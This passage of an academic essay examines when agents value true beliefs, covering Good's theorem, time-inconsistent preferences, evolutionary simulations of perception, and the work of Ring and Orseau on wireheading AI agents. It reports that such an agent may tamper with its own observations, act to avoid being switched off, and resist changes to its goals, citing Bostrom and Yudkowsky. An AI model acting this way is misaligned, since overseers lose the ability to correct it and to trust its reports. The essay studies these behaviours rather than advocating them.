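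The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to match a certain pattern, such as a camera image of a finished bridge, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If building a bridge took ten steps and the box could display the image in two, the agent would use the box even if it thought the probability that the box existed was only slightly more than 1 in 256.

The prediction-seeking agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It can score perfectly without an accurate picture of the world by making the box output only zeros, because it has then chosen the observations it has to predict.

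The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it gains most from observations it couldn't have predicted. It learns nothing new about the outside world from signals it programmed the box to produce, and constant use of the box would block the signals it could learn from. It is the only one of the four agents that stays out of the box, because only its goal depends on continuing to learn about the world.

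The other three agents need some accurate beliefs to find the box and program it. Ring and Orseau assume that each agent has explored enough to be fairly confident that the box exists. So accurate belief can be useful to an agent whose goal later leads it to stop collecting information.

### Knowing that the signals are false

An agent in the box can receive misleading observations without believing anything false. A man who holds a lit match under his thermostat to turn the heating off knows that the room is cold. Similarly, the reward-seeking agent uses the box because it correctly believes that the box will change its reward signal. Its history includes a record of the program it chose, so when the signal reads 1, it can correctly attribute this to the box.

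It can also keep learning, because it needs to replace only the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace the world's output altogether, so they can no longer observe the world. An agent in that position isn't necessarily deceived. If it stopped looking a month ago, it can still be right about what it saw then and suitably unsure about what has happened since. Its beliefs become less informative, as the grower's estimate of the cider price did when she stopped reading the market reports, but they can still follow its evidence.

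The novelist, by contrast, has to be fooled, because her pleasure comes from actually expecting to sell 200 more copies, not from seeing the number 200 written on paper. A goal that depends on perception can therefore leave an agent's beliefs accurate, but a goal that requires a particular belief gives the agent a reason to be wrong whenever that belief is false.

An agent in the box may still need to know a lot about the outside world. In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau suppose that something in the environment could rewrite or delete the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent could then lose its reward, and they argue that it would behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It would have reason to learn who might switch it off. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because it can protect itself only by looking at the world, and every surprise lowers its score.

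### Goals about the world as the agent models it

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that designers could avoid the problem by defining an agent's goals over its model of the environment instead of its observations. The agent would still use observations to work out what the world is like, but would judge its success by what the model implies about the world. People often have goals like this. A father who wants his daughter to be safe at sea doesn't want a pill that would convince him she is safe, because he can predict that it wouldn't make her any safer.

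Suppose a robot has to keep a water tank full. If its goal is a camera image of a full tank, it can succeed by holding a photograph in front of the lens. If its goal is the full tank itself, this trick is useless, because the robot's model predicts that the photograph won't add any water. The photograph would also hide leaks, so the robot has a reason to keep its camera clean, and the usual argument for free information applies to it again.

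Hibbard's remedy is only as good as the agent's model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the agent needs an accurate model. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward directly; the name recalls experiments in which rats received electrical stimulation of the brain.) But the paper argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding itself, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply if a bad model harms the agent in ways its designers will notice. But a robot whose model was right about everything except photographs could fill tanks reliably for years and still be fooled by a picture of one.

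The model the robot uses to judge its plans also matters. If the robot wants its model to show a full tank tomorrow, it could succeed by editing the model tonight, so it would have a reason to hold a false belief, as the novelist does. But if it wants the tank itself to be full, and uses today's model to predict tomorrow's water level, it will predict that editing the model adds no water. Tom Everitt and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent judge possible futures by its current goal rather than one it might have later.

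## What an agent wants its later self to believe when its goals will change

An agent that judges possible futures by its current goal may expect to have a different goal by the time it acts. Good's theorem doesn't establish whether such an agent should learn more before then, because the proof assumes that the one who learns and the one who acts want the same thing. For example, should the carter ask the innkeeper about the bridge tonight if he knows that by tomorrow morning he will want to lose the cart?

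### The carter who will want to lose his cart

Tonight he values the options as he always has. Tomorrow he will value crossing the bridge at 0 if it is sound and 10 if it isn't, and taking the road at 4. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Bridge sound (0.7) | Bridge unsound (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 10 tonight, 0 tomorrow | 0 tonight, 10 tomorrow |
| Take the road | 6 tonight, 4 tomorrow | 6 tonight, 4 tomorrow |

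If he doesn't ask, then tomorrow he will expect 3 from the bridge and 4 from the road, so he will take the road, which he values at 6 tonight. If he does ask, he will take the road when the bridge is sound and cross when it isn't. Tomorrow he will value that plan at 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, which is 1.8 more than without the answer. But tonight he values it at only 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2, which is 1.8 less than 6, so he has a reason not to hear the answer even though it is free and true.

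He may not be sure that he will change. If the change comes with probability *q*, the answer is worth 1.8 to him when it doesn't come and −1.8 when it does, so overall it is worth

1.8(1 − *q*) − 1.8*q* = 1.8(1 − 2*q*).

At *q* = 0.1 this is 1.44. It falls to zero at *q* = 1/2, and above that he would rather not know. So a carter who fears a complete reversal of his goal still has reason to ask, as long as he thinks the reversal is less likely than not.

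The harm arises because the two goals are opposed. Suppose he might instead wake up wanting only to visit his sister, who lives on the road. If he did, he would take the road whatever he knew, so the answer would make no difference. Overall, the answer would be worth 1.8(1 − *q*), which is positive unless the change is certain. Many real changes are probably more like this one. For example, the grower who turns to wildflowers has no use for the cider price, but she won't use it against apples either.

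When the goals are opposed, the carter may want to mislead his later self, not just keep him ignorant. Tonight he values crossing at 7 and taking the road at 6, so he wants his later self to cross. His later self will cross if he thinks the bridge has more than a 0.4 chance of being unsound, so tonight's carter would gain by leaving a note saying the timbers are probably rotten. He would gain even more by asking the innkeeper and writing down the opposite of what he heard, if he could then forget having done so. His later self would then cross only when the bridge was sound, which is worth 8.8 by tonight's goal.

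The carter's note is deceptive, but nobody in this story has a dishonest belief in the sense used here. Tonight's carter believes the innkeeper, and tomorrow's carter trusts a note in his own handwriting, which is ordinarily good evidence. The plan works only if tomorrow's carter doesn't remember what he used to want. If he does, he will realise that he wrote the note to get himself across a sound bridge, and he will ignore it.

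### Choosing to stop learning

People often expect to disagree with their later selves. On Sunday, a man may want to get up early the next day but expect that he'll want to stay in bed when morning comes. Carrillo and Mariotti showed in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000) that such a conflict can make someone stop learning even when learning is free.

They treat a person as a series of selves playing a game with one another. Each self decides how much to consume of something, such as cigarettes, that is pleasant now but may do harm later. The person doesn't know how much harm it does, but she can gather evidence without effort or expense. Her preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that what she wants to do on a given day changes when that day arrives. She also can't commit her later selves to consume less or to avoid gathering evidence.

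In a simplified example with invented numbers, a cigarette gives a smoker 1 unit of pleasure immediately and does either 1.5 or 3 units of harm on a later day, which she thinks are equally likely. She counts anything that happens after the current day at half its value. When she thinks today about tomorrow's cigarette, she counts both the pleasure and the harm at half, so she wants to smoke it only if the harm is less than 1. Tomorrow she will count the pleasure in full and the harm still at half, so she will smoke if she expects the harm to be less than 2.

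While she doesn't know the answer, she expects 2.25 units of harm, so she abstains every day. If she learns that the harm is 3, she will still abstain. If she learns that it is 1.5, she will smoke today and gain 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, but she will also smoke on every later day, and today she counts each of those days as a loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One later day cancels today's gain, so with two or more later days she prefers not to find out. If she always expects to have several days left, each later self will reason the same way, and she will never find out. A self who knew she was on her last day would choose to find out, since she would have no later self to restrain.

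Learning can also be self-fulfilling. If she expects to look tomorrow anyway, refusing to look today won't protect her, so she may as well look now. Carrillo and Mariotti's model has several equilibria, meaning patterns of choices in which each self does the best she can, given her current beliefs and what the later selves will do. In one, the person likewise learns everything, and in others she stops. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for all the selves than the one with complete learning.

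The smoker always wants a pleasant life with extra weight on the current day, so what she wants done about Tuesday's cigarette changes between Monday and Tuesday. That change is enough to violate the assumption in Good's proof, even if one could say that her final goal stays the same. Like the carter who doesn't ask the innkeeper, she has no false beliefs.

### Managing one's own confidence

Ignorance can also keep a person working. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole built on Carrillo and Mariotti's result to explain why people protect a good opinion of themselves. They mention that people may enjoy that opinion for its own sake, but they focus on someone who wants confidence only because it will keep her from giving up.

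Suppose a violinist has an audition in spring. In autumn, she values a place in the orchestra at 10 and the effort of a winter's practice at -3, so she thinks the practice is worthwhile if it would give her more than a 0.3 chance of a place. When winter comes, the practice is immediate but the place is still in the future, and she values the place at only 6. She will then practise only if she thinks it would give her more than a 0.5 chance.

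Her chance depends on her talent. She gives a probability of 0.1 to its being 0.2, a probability of 0.4 to its being 0.4, and a probability of 0.5 to its being 0.8. The average is 0.58, so if she learns nothing more, she will practise. Her teacher offers to tell her exactly how talented she is. There are two ways his opinion could change what she does:

- If her chance is 0.2, she will give up, which saves her 3 − 2 = 1. This adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the value of asking.
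- If her chance is 0.4, she will also give up, although in autumn she thinks she should practise, and this loses her 4 − 3 = 1. It takes away 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

His opinion is therefore worth −0.3 to her in autumn. If we swap the first two probabilities, she would still practise without his opinion, but it would be worth 0.3. Bénabou and Tirole describe this as a trade-off between avoiding overconfidence and maintaining confidence. If the violinist gave the future full weight, she would have no need to maintain her confidence, and asking could never harm her. Asking also couldn't harm her in autumn if her confidence was already too low to make her practise, because the teacher could only encourage her.

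According to Bénabou and Tirole, the same motive may explain why people sometimes sabotage themselves. In experiments, some people with fragile confidence have chosen to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. A bad score is then very weak evidence about their intelligence.

People often learn bad news before they can avoid it. If the violinist has already read her teacher's letter, she can influence only whether she will remember what it said. She might burn the letter, stay away from his other pupils, or quarrel with him so that she remembers the quarrel instead. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people can affect their memories in this way, within limits and sometimes only with effort or sacrifice, and that people know they do it.

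This knowledge limits how far the violinist can mislead herself. Suppose that half of all pupils get a discouraging letter. If she always kept such letters, she could be sure from an empty drawer that she hadn't received one. If she burns 60% of them, the chance that she received one and burned it, given an empty drawer, is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. If she burns all of them, the chance is one half, the same as before she looked, so she can't take any comfort from an empty drawer even if her teacher never wrote. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that denial can leave a person worse off on average, but that she may still practise it because she is tempted to burn each bad letter when it arrives. They find that the same person may end up anywhere from systematic denial to complete honesty with herself, depending on what she expects of herself.

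Charles Darwin, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote, made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

The model makes it harder to say whose belief is dishonest. The violinist is honest each time she considers her talent, because she follows the evidence she has and allows for what may be missing. But her earlier wants influenced what evidence she would have, so what she did over the whole winter is hard to distinguish from motivated reasoning.

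Ignorance doesn't always serve the earlier self, as it does in these models. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, consider someone who doesn't know how weak her will is. Suppose she is choosing between a university degree and an apprenticeship. If she knew that she would keep putting off the hard work of a degree, she would start the apprenticeship now. But she overestimates how likely she is to be disciplined next year, so she plans to go to university then. Learning about her self-control takes time, even if it requires nothing else, and she puts that off too. Her failure to learn is a mistake because she may end up with neither qualification, which is worse by her original standards.

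### Diners who declined to know

*Strategic Self-Ignorance* (Thunström, Nordström and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on whether people avoid free information about harm to their later selves. The researchers offered 148 people in Stockholm a lunch of either chicken with bulgur or roast beef with glass noodles. The diners knew that one meal contained 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which. After they had chosen, the researchers told 55 of them the answer. The other 93 had to pick up one of two folded sheets of paper, knowing which one gave the answer. Everyone could then change their meal. Of the 93, 54 (58%) picked the sheet without the answer.

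Among the people who had first chosen the 900-calorie chicken, those who declined the information ate 798 calories on average, and those who accepted it ate 546. This comparison alone shows little, since people who don't care about calories might both decline to read about them and eat more. But the researchers had randomly assigned people either to have a choice about the information or to be told regardless. Among those who had first chosen the chicken, people with a choice averaged 676 calories, and people who were told regardless averaged 558. These averages should have been about the same if the information would have made no difference to the people who declined it. So it seems that many of them would have eaten less if they had known.

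The result doesn't fit Carrillo and Mariotti's explanation, because their smoker avoids the facts to stop herself smoking, whereas the diners ate more. Thunström and colleagues instead suggest that a diner feels less guilty about eating more than she thinks she should if she doesn't know that her meal is fattening. They based the Stockholm experiment on research about how people treat others, with the diner's later self in place of the other person. In one game from that research, which Trimmer and colleagues describe, players choose between getting 6 and getting 5, but taking the 6 may leave a stranger with 1 instead of 5. Only 56% of players accepted a free chance to find out whether it would.

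If the guilt explanation is right, people who favour the present more strongly should be more likely to decline. The researchers measured this preference with hypothetical questions about money, and found the predicted relationship only after they removed five extreme answers. On average, the diners didn't favour the present.

Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic ignorance of health risk*, tried again with 201 people recruited in Copenhagen, and 46% of those offered the information declined it. This time neither weak self-control nor a preference for the present made people more likely to decline. The researchers favour a different explanation, that diners stay ignorant so they can comfort themselves with the thought that their meal is probably the light one. As this explanation predicts, people who declined ate more than people who had never been offered the information,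 and were more inclined to play down the calories in their meal. But people who already felt sure their meal was light would also have had little reason to check, and the researchers couldn't ask about prior beliefs without affecting the results.

Both experiments support the claim that people turn down free and relevant facts. They are weaker evidence that people do this because they expect their goals to change, since a diner may just want to enjoy her lunch now, without trying to influence what she does later.

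### When the later goal is unknown

The carter can protect tonight's goal because he knows what he will want tomorrow. The student, who expects her goals to change by the time she is forty but doesn't know how, can't do this because she can't tell which facts her later self would use against her current goals. She therefore has no reason to avoid learning any particular fact, and she can use what she learns for her current goals in the meantime.

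She may also want to prepare for whatever she comes to want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps considered a person who chooses a menu now and a dish from it later. If she never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that includes it, and meets one further condition, we can describe her as if she were unsure of her own future tastes. She values a menu *M* at

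Σₛ max uₛ(x), where x is any dish in *M*.

Here *s* stands for a taste she might have later, and uₛ(x) for how much she would then value dish *x*, weighted by how much that taste counts. Like the value of learning in Good's proof, this is a sum of maxima. Adding a dish can't reduce any maximum, so it can't make the menu worse. Knowledge can't make her worse off either, if it gives her more options and she judges the results by what she will want at the time.

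Broad knowledge is more useful to an agent than narrow knowledge if she is uncertain enough about what she will want. Suppose a course in shipping law would be worth 10 if she comes to want a career in shipping and 0 if she doesn't, while a course in statistics would be worth 6 whatever she comes to want. If she has three equally likely futures and only one involves shipping, the law course is worth 3.3 on average, so she should study statistics. She should choose law only if she is more than 60% sure that she will want a career in shipping.

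Kreps's formula doesn't fit everyone. A dieter might prefer a restaurant that serves no puddings, because she expects to order one if she can. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later developed a theory of temptation that allows for such people. The dieter and Kreps's diner may have equally good information about their future tastes, but only the diner wants those tastes satisfied.

### Whose goals should count

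In his calculation, the carter counts only what he wants tonight. If he judged tomorrow's choice by tomorrow's goal, as Kreps's diner does, he would ask the innkeeper and expect 5.8 instead of 4. So he has to decide how much his later goals matter before he can decide whether his later self should know the truth.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that we should give weight to all our selves. On his view, a person should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. If the carter is certain to change, and gives tomorrow's goal a weight of *v* and tonight's a weight of 1 − *v*, the innkeeper's answer is worth

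1.8*v* − 1.8(1 − *v*) = 1.8(2*v* − 1).

If the agent gives tonight's and tomorrow's goals equal weight, asking is worth nothing to him, but if tomorrow's goal counts for more, he should ask. Adding the values under the two goals makes sense only if we can measure them on the same scale, which is hard to do for real goals.

The right weights are also hard to determine. Ignoring later goals seems unreasonable in ordinary cases. A young man who hates the thought of retirement would be foolish to burn his pension papers so that his older self couldn't find the money. But someone who expects to become cruel can reasonably refuse to help her later self find victims. Counting only the later goals that a person would approve of now would give no weight to the young man's later wish to retire. Perhaps the weight should depend on how the goal will change. The carter might defer to a new goal that he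 reached by careful thought but not to one that came from a blow to the head.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, change what we care about and also teach us something we couldn't have known beforehand. A childless woman can't work out how much she would value being a parent by imagining it. Paul suggests that she decide based partly on whether she wants to discover what that life is like. If Paul is right, a person can sometimes foresee that her goals will change without knowing what the new ones would be worth to her. She then can't calculate a weighted average or be confident that keeping her later self ignorant would serve any purpose.

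### Binding the later self or keeping the goal

If the carter still sides with tonight's goal, he has better options than ignorance. He could hire a driver tonight and pay him to cross if the bridge is sound and take the road if it isn't, whatever anyone tells him in the morning. The table shows each arrangement's value, judged by tonight's goal.

| | Later self bound to tonight's goal | Later self free to choose |
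|---|---|---|
| Carter asks the innkeeper | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Carter doesn't ask | 7 | 6 |

Asking leaves him 1.8 worse off if he can't bind his later self, but 1.8 better off if he can, which is the same gain as when his goal wasn't going to change. Ignorance is therefore a substitute for control over what he will do later. This is why it matters that Carrillo and Mariotti's smoker can't commit herself. Christensen and Murooka similarly find that, when learning is free, the person in their model no longer fails to learn if she can commit to her future actions.

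Derek Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to, even if he later begs her. He doesn't have to hide anything from his older self, not even exactly what the land is worth, because his older self can't revoke the document.

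People with no lawyer or loyal spouse to hold them to a plan may have to rely on rules of their own, such as never smoking before dinner. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and personal rules*, explain how such a rule can work. People don't fully remember their past motives, so they judge their willpower by what they have done. Breaking the rule once would therefore damage a person's confidence that she can keep it, which gives her a reason to keep it. But she may then follow the rule too rigidly, as in Bénabou and Tirole's examples of miserliness and workaholism. Any method of binding a later self carries a similar risk if that self will know something the earlier self didn't allow for.

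The carter could also try to keep his goal from changing. If he succeeded, he would get the results in the left-hand column of the table without having to hire anyone. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's prediction that intelligent agents will usually resist changes to their final goals. The more an agent expects to lose from a change, the more reason it has to resist. The carter can expect 8.8 if he keeps his goal and asks, and 6 if he loses it and stays ignorant, so he should give up at most 2.8 to prevent the change. If he were only going to start wanting to visit his sister, the figures would be the same, since he would take the road either way, and he would still have a reason to resist the change but no reason to stay ignorant.

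Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because once an agent has dropped a goal, it can no longer fail to take suitable means to it. This seems right about the carter tomorrow, who will make no mistake by having new goals. It is less convincing about him tonight, while he still has his old goal and can do something to protect it.

An agent needs knowledge both to bind its later self and to resist a change in its goals. The nobleman has to know how the law works, how reliable his wife is, and how men like him tend to change with age. If the grower foresees that by next year she will want every tree felled, she has a reason to find out why, so that she can prevent the change. She also has to read her post to know which letter is about the felling grant.

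## What evolutionary simulations show about one goal and many

The agents considered so far can usually learn the truth if they want to. The carter can ask the innkeeper, and the grower can read her post. But animals and people rely on senses they didn't choose, and natural selection favours whatever senses lead to the most offspring, accurate or not. Researchers have simulated this process with players whose perception serves either one goal or many. In the simulations, a goal is a payoff function, which assigns a value to each thing a player might choose.

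### Perception tuned to a single payoff

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) argue in *The interface theory of perception* that natural selection tunes perception to payoffs, so what we see can guide our actions without resembling the world. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue icon in the corner of the screen helps you open a file, though the file itself isn't blue or in the corner of the computer. Most vision scientists think instead that natural selection has made human perception largely accurate, because animals that see what is there should do better than animals that don't.

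In one game, players compete for territories that each contain between 0 and 100 units of a resource such as water. The payoff is greatest near 50 units, since an animal with too little water dies of thirst and one with too much drowns. Each player sees the quantity only as one of four colours. A truth-tuned player sees red from 0 to 25 units, yellow from 25 to 50, green from 50 to 75, and blue above that. A payoff-tuned player sees blue where the payoff is highest, around 50, and red where it is lowest, at both ends of the scale.

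The truth-tuned player estimates quantities well but payoffs badly. A green territory might contain 51 units, which is almost ideal, or 74, which is worth less than a quarter as much. Yellow territories cover the same range of payoffs, so telling yellow from green doesn't help this player choose. The payoff-tuned player can't tell 5 units from 95, but it doesn't need to. In many versions of the game, payoff-tuned players drove truth-tuned players to extinction. Truth-tuned players could compete only if the payoff rose or fell steadily with quantity, because both kinds of perception then sort territories in much the same way.

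Hoffman and colleagues think we shouldn't expect such payoffs in general, partly because they make up a vanishingly small share of all possible payoff functions. We can infer little from this about the payoffs animals actually face. Their better reason is that bodies need moderate amounts of many things, such as salt.

Accurate perception can also survive if acquiring information reduces an agent's payoff only slightly. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, had a player that saw exact quantities compete against two players that saw three colours, one tuned to quantity and the other to payoff. When information didn't reduce payoffs, the exact player did best. Against a payoff-tuned opponent it earned 64.5 on average, whereas another payoff-tuned player would have earned 61.8. But the payoff-tuned player won once acquiring information took more than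 about 4.3% of the exact player's payoff. When each territory contained 30 kinds of resource, a loss of 0.5% was enough for the payoff-tuned player to win.

The exact player lost because gathering its knowledge took too much energy, which Good's theorem allows. The three-colour truth-tuned player used no more energy than its payoff-tuned rival, but lost because its colours recorded less useful facts. Mark and colleagues concluded only that natural selection *can* eliminate accurate perception. Hoffman's *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2016) makes the stronger claim that accurate perception is never fitter than payoff-tuned perception of equal complexity. This is plausible if the payoff function never changes, because a payoff-tuned player can then use all its colours to track the one thing that matters to it.

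### A stick for burning and a stick for fighting

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) object that these games give each player only one task. People use the same eyes for many tasks. Someone looking at a stick might want to know whether it would make good kindling or a good weapon.

Suppose there are four sticks on the ground. One is dry and strong, one is dry and weak, one is wet and strong, and one is wet and weak. Kindling has to be dry, and a weapon has to be strong. A perceiver that registers only dryness will always find kindling, but when it needs a weapon it can't tell which sticks are strong, so it picks a strong one half the time. The table shows how often different perceivers pick a suitable stick, if they need kindling and weapons equally often.

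| What the perceiver registers | Needs kindling | Needs a weapon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only dryness | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Only strength | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whichever it needs now | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The argument for accuracy holds only if perception serves several largely unrelated goals and stays the same when the goal changes. If every dry stick were strong and every wet one weak, registering dryness would be enough for both tasks. And if perception could change with the goal, a perceiver could do perfectly well without ever registering both properties at once, as the one in the last row does. The perceiver's actions can still change with its goal, so it can see the same four sticks in the same way but reach for a different one.

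If perception were tuned to a stick's average usefulness across all tasks, as a defender of Hoffman might suggest, the dry weak stick and the wet strong stick would look equally useful, because each is good for one task. A perceiver choosing between only those two would pick the wrong one half the time. Berke and colleagues object that an animal's success depends on how useful a thing is for its current task, not on its average usefulness.

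### From one payoff function to 2,000

Berke and colleagues tested the argument with simulations based on the earlier ones. Their resource came in 11 quantities, and each player saw every quantity as either red or green. They counted a player's perception as accurate if it preserved the order of the quantities, with a single boundary separating red from green. For example, a player that saw 1 to 6 as red and 7 to 11 as green was accurate, but one that saw only the middle quantities as green was not. Only about 1% of the possible colourings were accurate, so random starting points and random mutations both favoured inaccuracy.

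Each simulation began with 1,000 players whose colourings were random. In every generation, each player made 100 choices among two or more quantities, and for each choice the program picked a payoff function at random from a fixed set. The player knew which function applied, worked out whether red or green was worth more on average, and took something of that colour. It couldn't change its colouring. Players had offspring in proportion to their total payoffs, and each of an offspring's 11 colours had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching. The researchers excluded payoff functions that only rose or only fell, because those would trivially have favoured accuracy. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of nine set sizes.

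The most common colouring at the end was accurate in 8% of simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With one function, accurate colourings tended to arise when the payoff was higher at one end of the scale, so that a colouring tuned to the payoff also happened to preserve the order. With 2,000 functions, 84% of individual players had accurate colourings by the end, and another 11% had only one quantity out of place, at one end of the scale.

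Accurate perception can evolve with two goals rather than hundreds if the two differ enough. Many of the random payoff functions in the first set of simulations were alike. In a second set, Berke and colleagues used only two functions and varied how much they overlapped. When the two were almost identical, about 10% of simulations ended with accurate perception. When they overlapped by half, 91% did, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them did. The shape of the functions may explain part of this. Two broad payoff functions can overlap so little only if they peak towards opposite ends of the scale, and a payoff that is higher at one end sometimes favours a single boundary on its own.

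"Accurate" also has a modest meaning here, because a player with two colours and one boundary knows only whether a quantity is high or low.

### Which distinctions are worth keeping

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint posted in March 2026 without peer review, supplies proofs where Berke and colleagues had only simulations. Suppose a perceiver can't tell two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, apart. This matters for a task only if the two states have different values for it. Dalla Riva measures how much it matters across all tasks by

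σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²].

Here f(w) is the value of state w for a task, and E is the average over tasks, with common or important tasks counting for more. A fixed way of perceiving loses nothing if and only if it never confuses two states for which σ² is greater than zero.

In the stick example, suppose a stick's value is 1 if it suits the task and 0 if it doesn't, and a fraction *q* of tasks require a weapon. A perceiver that registers only dryness can at best estimate every stick's value as a weapon at 1/2. This estimate has a squared error of 1/4, so its average loss is *q*/4. A perceiver that registers only strength loses (1 − *q*)/4, and one that registers both loses nothing. A perceiver that can register only one property should register the one it needs more often. If it never needs a weapon, *q* is zero and it loses nothing by ignoring strength, so the proof is consistent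 with Hoffman's view when there is only one task.

An agent that takes on a new task still needs the distinctions its old tasks required, and it may need more. So the more varied its tasks are, the more accurate its perception must be to serve them all, up to the number of distinctions it can make. But it has no reason to register facts that affect none of its tasks, such as how many knots a stick has.

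Selection also often fails to preserve distinctions that matter only a little. Dalla Riva simulated players that could have told all 11 states apart. When the tasks gave the two states in every pair clearly different values, about 65% of players came to distinguish all 11. With a less favourable mix of tasks, about 15% did. When some pairs differed very little in value, almost none did, because mutation introduced confusions faster than selection could remove them.

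### Payoffs that change over time

Accuracy may help even a player with only one goal at a time, if that goal changes. In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, Hummel imagines that the best amount of a resource changes between Wednesday and Thursday, say from 50 to 75. To a player tuned to Wednesday's payoffs, 75 looks the same as 25, which is now a terrible amount. A truth-tuned player sees 75 and 25 as different colours, so it can adapt by choosing a different colour without changing how it sees. The argument holds whether the player's needs changed or its surroundings did.

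In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection about changing environments. They imagine sparrows that eat worms, which evolve to be smaller. A sparrow tuned to the old payoffs will treat the old number of worms as ideal and go hungry, while one that notices the worms' size will look for bigger worms or more of them. In their model, two resources fluctuate slightly out of step with each other, and the payoff depends partly on the difference. A payoff-tuned species does better at first, but a species that roughly tracks the fluctuations eventually overtakes it. Angelucci and colleagues describe the model as a sketch, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that the payoff-tuned species judges everything by the payoffs it started with.

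Natural selection also can't favour animals for being ready for a change that hasn't happened yet. If the old conditions last for a thousand generations, the payoff-tuned players may have driven the truth-tuned ones to extinction before the change comes. Dragonflies, for example, find water for their eggs by looking for horizontally polarised light. Hoffman and colleagues note that this usually works, but that oil slicks and shiny tombstones reflect the same kind of light, so dragonflies sometimes lay eggs where the eggs can't survive.

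A goal that changes repeatedly can favour accurate perception about as strongly as many goals at once. In another of Dalla Riva's simulations, some populations faced one randomly chosen task in each generation and others faced 1,000. Their perception ended up about equally good, although the populations with one task improved less steadily. A single unforeseen change, by contrast, comes too late to influence the senses an animal already has.

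### If perception retunes itself

Berke and colleagues accept that their argument fails if perception changes to suit each goal, but they think human perception mostly doesn't. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. Some experiments seem to show that a person's situation affects what she sees. In one, hills looked steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. But when other researchers gave participants a different explanation for the backpacks, the effect disappeared, which suggests that people had been guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the question is still deeply controversial.

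If perception can retune itself, Hoffman's conclusion could still hold with many goals instead of one. The perceiver in the last row of the table would do as well as the one that registers both properties, while making only one distinction at a time. However, it would still need senses that could detect both dryness and strength, and what it noticed while pursuing one goal might be useless for the next. For example, if it gathers dry sticks for a fire and a wolf appears after dark, when it can no longer examine them, it will not know which sticks are strong.

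### From perception to belief

A payoff-tuned player need not believe anything false. When it sees red, it can't tell whether a territory contains 5 units or 95, but it can give each possibility the credence its evidence supports, and it correctly believes that the territory is worth little. Berke and colleagues gave every player in their simulations knowledge of the current payoff function and what each colour is worth under it, so the simulations can't show whether natural selection would produce that knowledge. The simulations also don't test true beliefs against false ones.

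Hoffman makes a broader claim that would affect belief more directly. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, he and his co-authors say that space-time, physical objects and properties such as shape are the wrong terms for describing reality. If so, even the belief that there are four sticks on the ground is wrong in some way. Hummel objects that if this were true, we could never know it. The games don't support a claim this broad, because they assume a world with real quantities in a real order and test only how well players track them.

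The argument from many goals can apply to beliefs, but only if they also serve many goals and stay the same when those goals change. People's beliefs certainly serve many goals. It is less clear that they stay the same, since a person may find it easier to change her mind about a stick than to change how it looks. The grower used one belief about her soil's acidity first for apples and then for wildflowers, so an error that happened to suit her apples could have ruined her meadow. But if she could believe the soil was good whenever she tried to sell the land and poor whenever she bought fertiliser, having many goals would give her much less reason to be accurate.

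## When agents trained on many goals must learn an accurate model

A poor crop gives the grower a reason to doubt her mistaken belief that her soil suits apples, but it cannot show that she was wrong to stop wanting apples. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that artificial systems learn under the same imbalance, so that training corrects what they believe but not what they want.

Yudkowsky makes the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers train most modern systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a system to reduce its errors. A false belief leads to false predictions, which count as errors, so training tends to remove the belief. There is also roughly one right answer about what the environment is like, so training should push very different systems towards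 it. Goals have no single right answer in this sense, because two goals can lead to the same behaviour in every training case and different behaviour everywhere else. Nothing in training then favours the intended goal. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured the ancestors who left the most descendants, yet although those descendants can fly to the Moon, few of them want as many children as possible.

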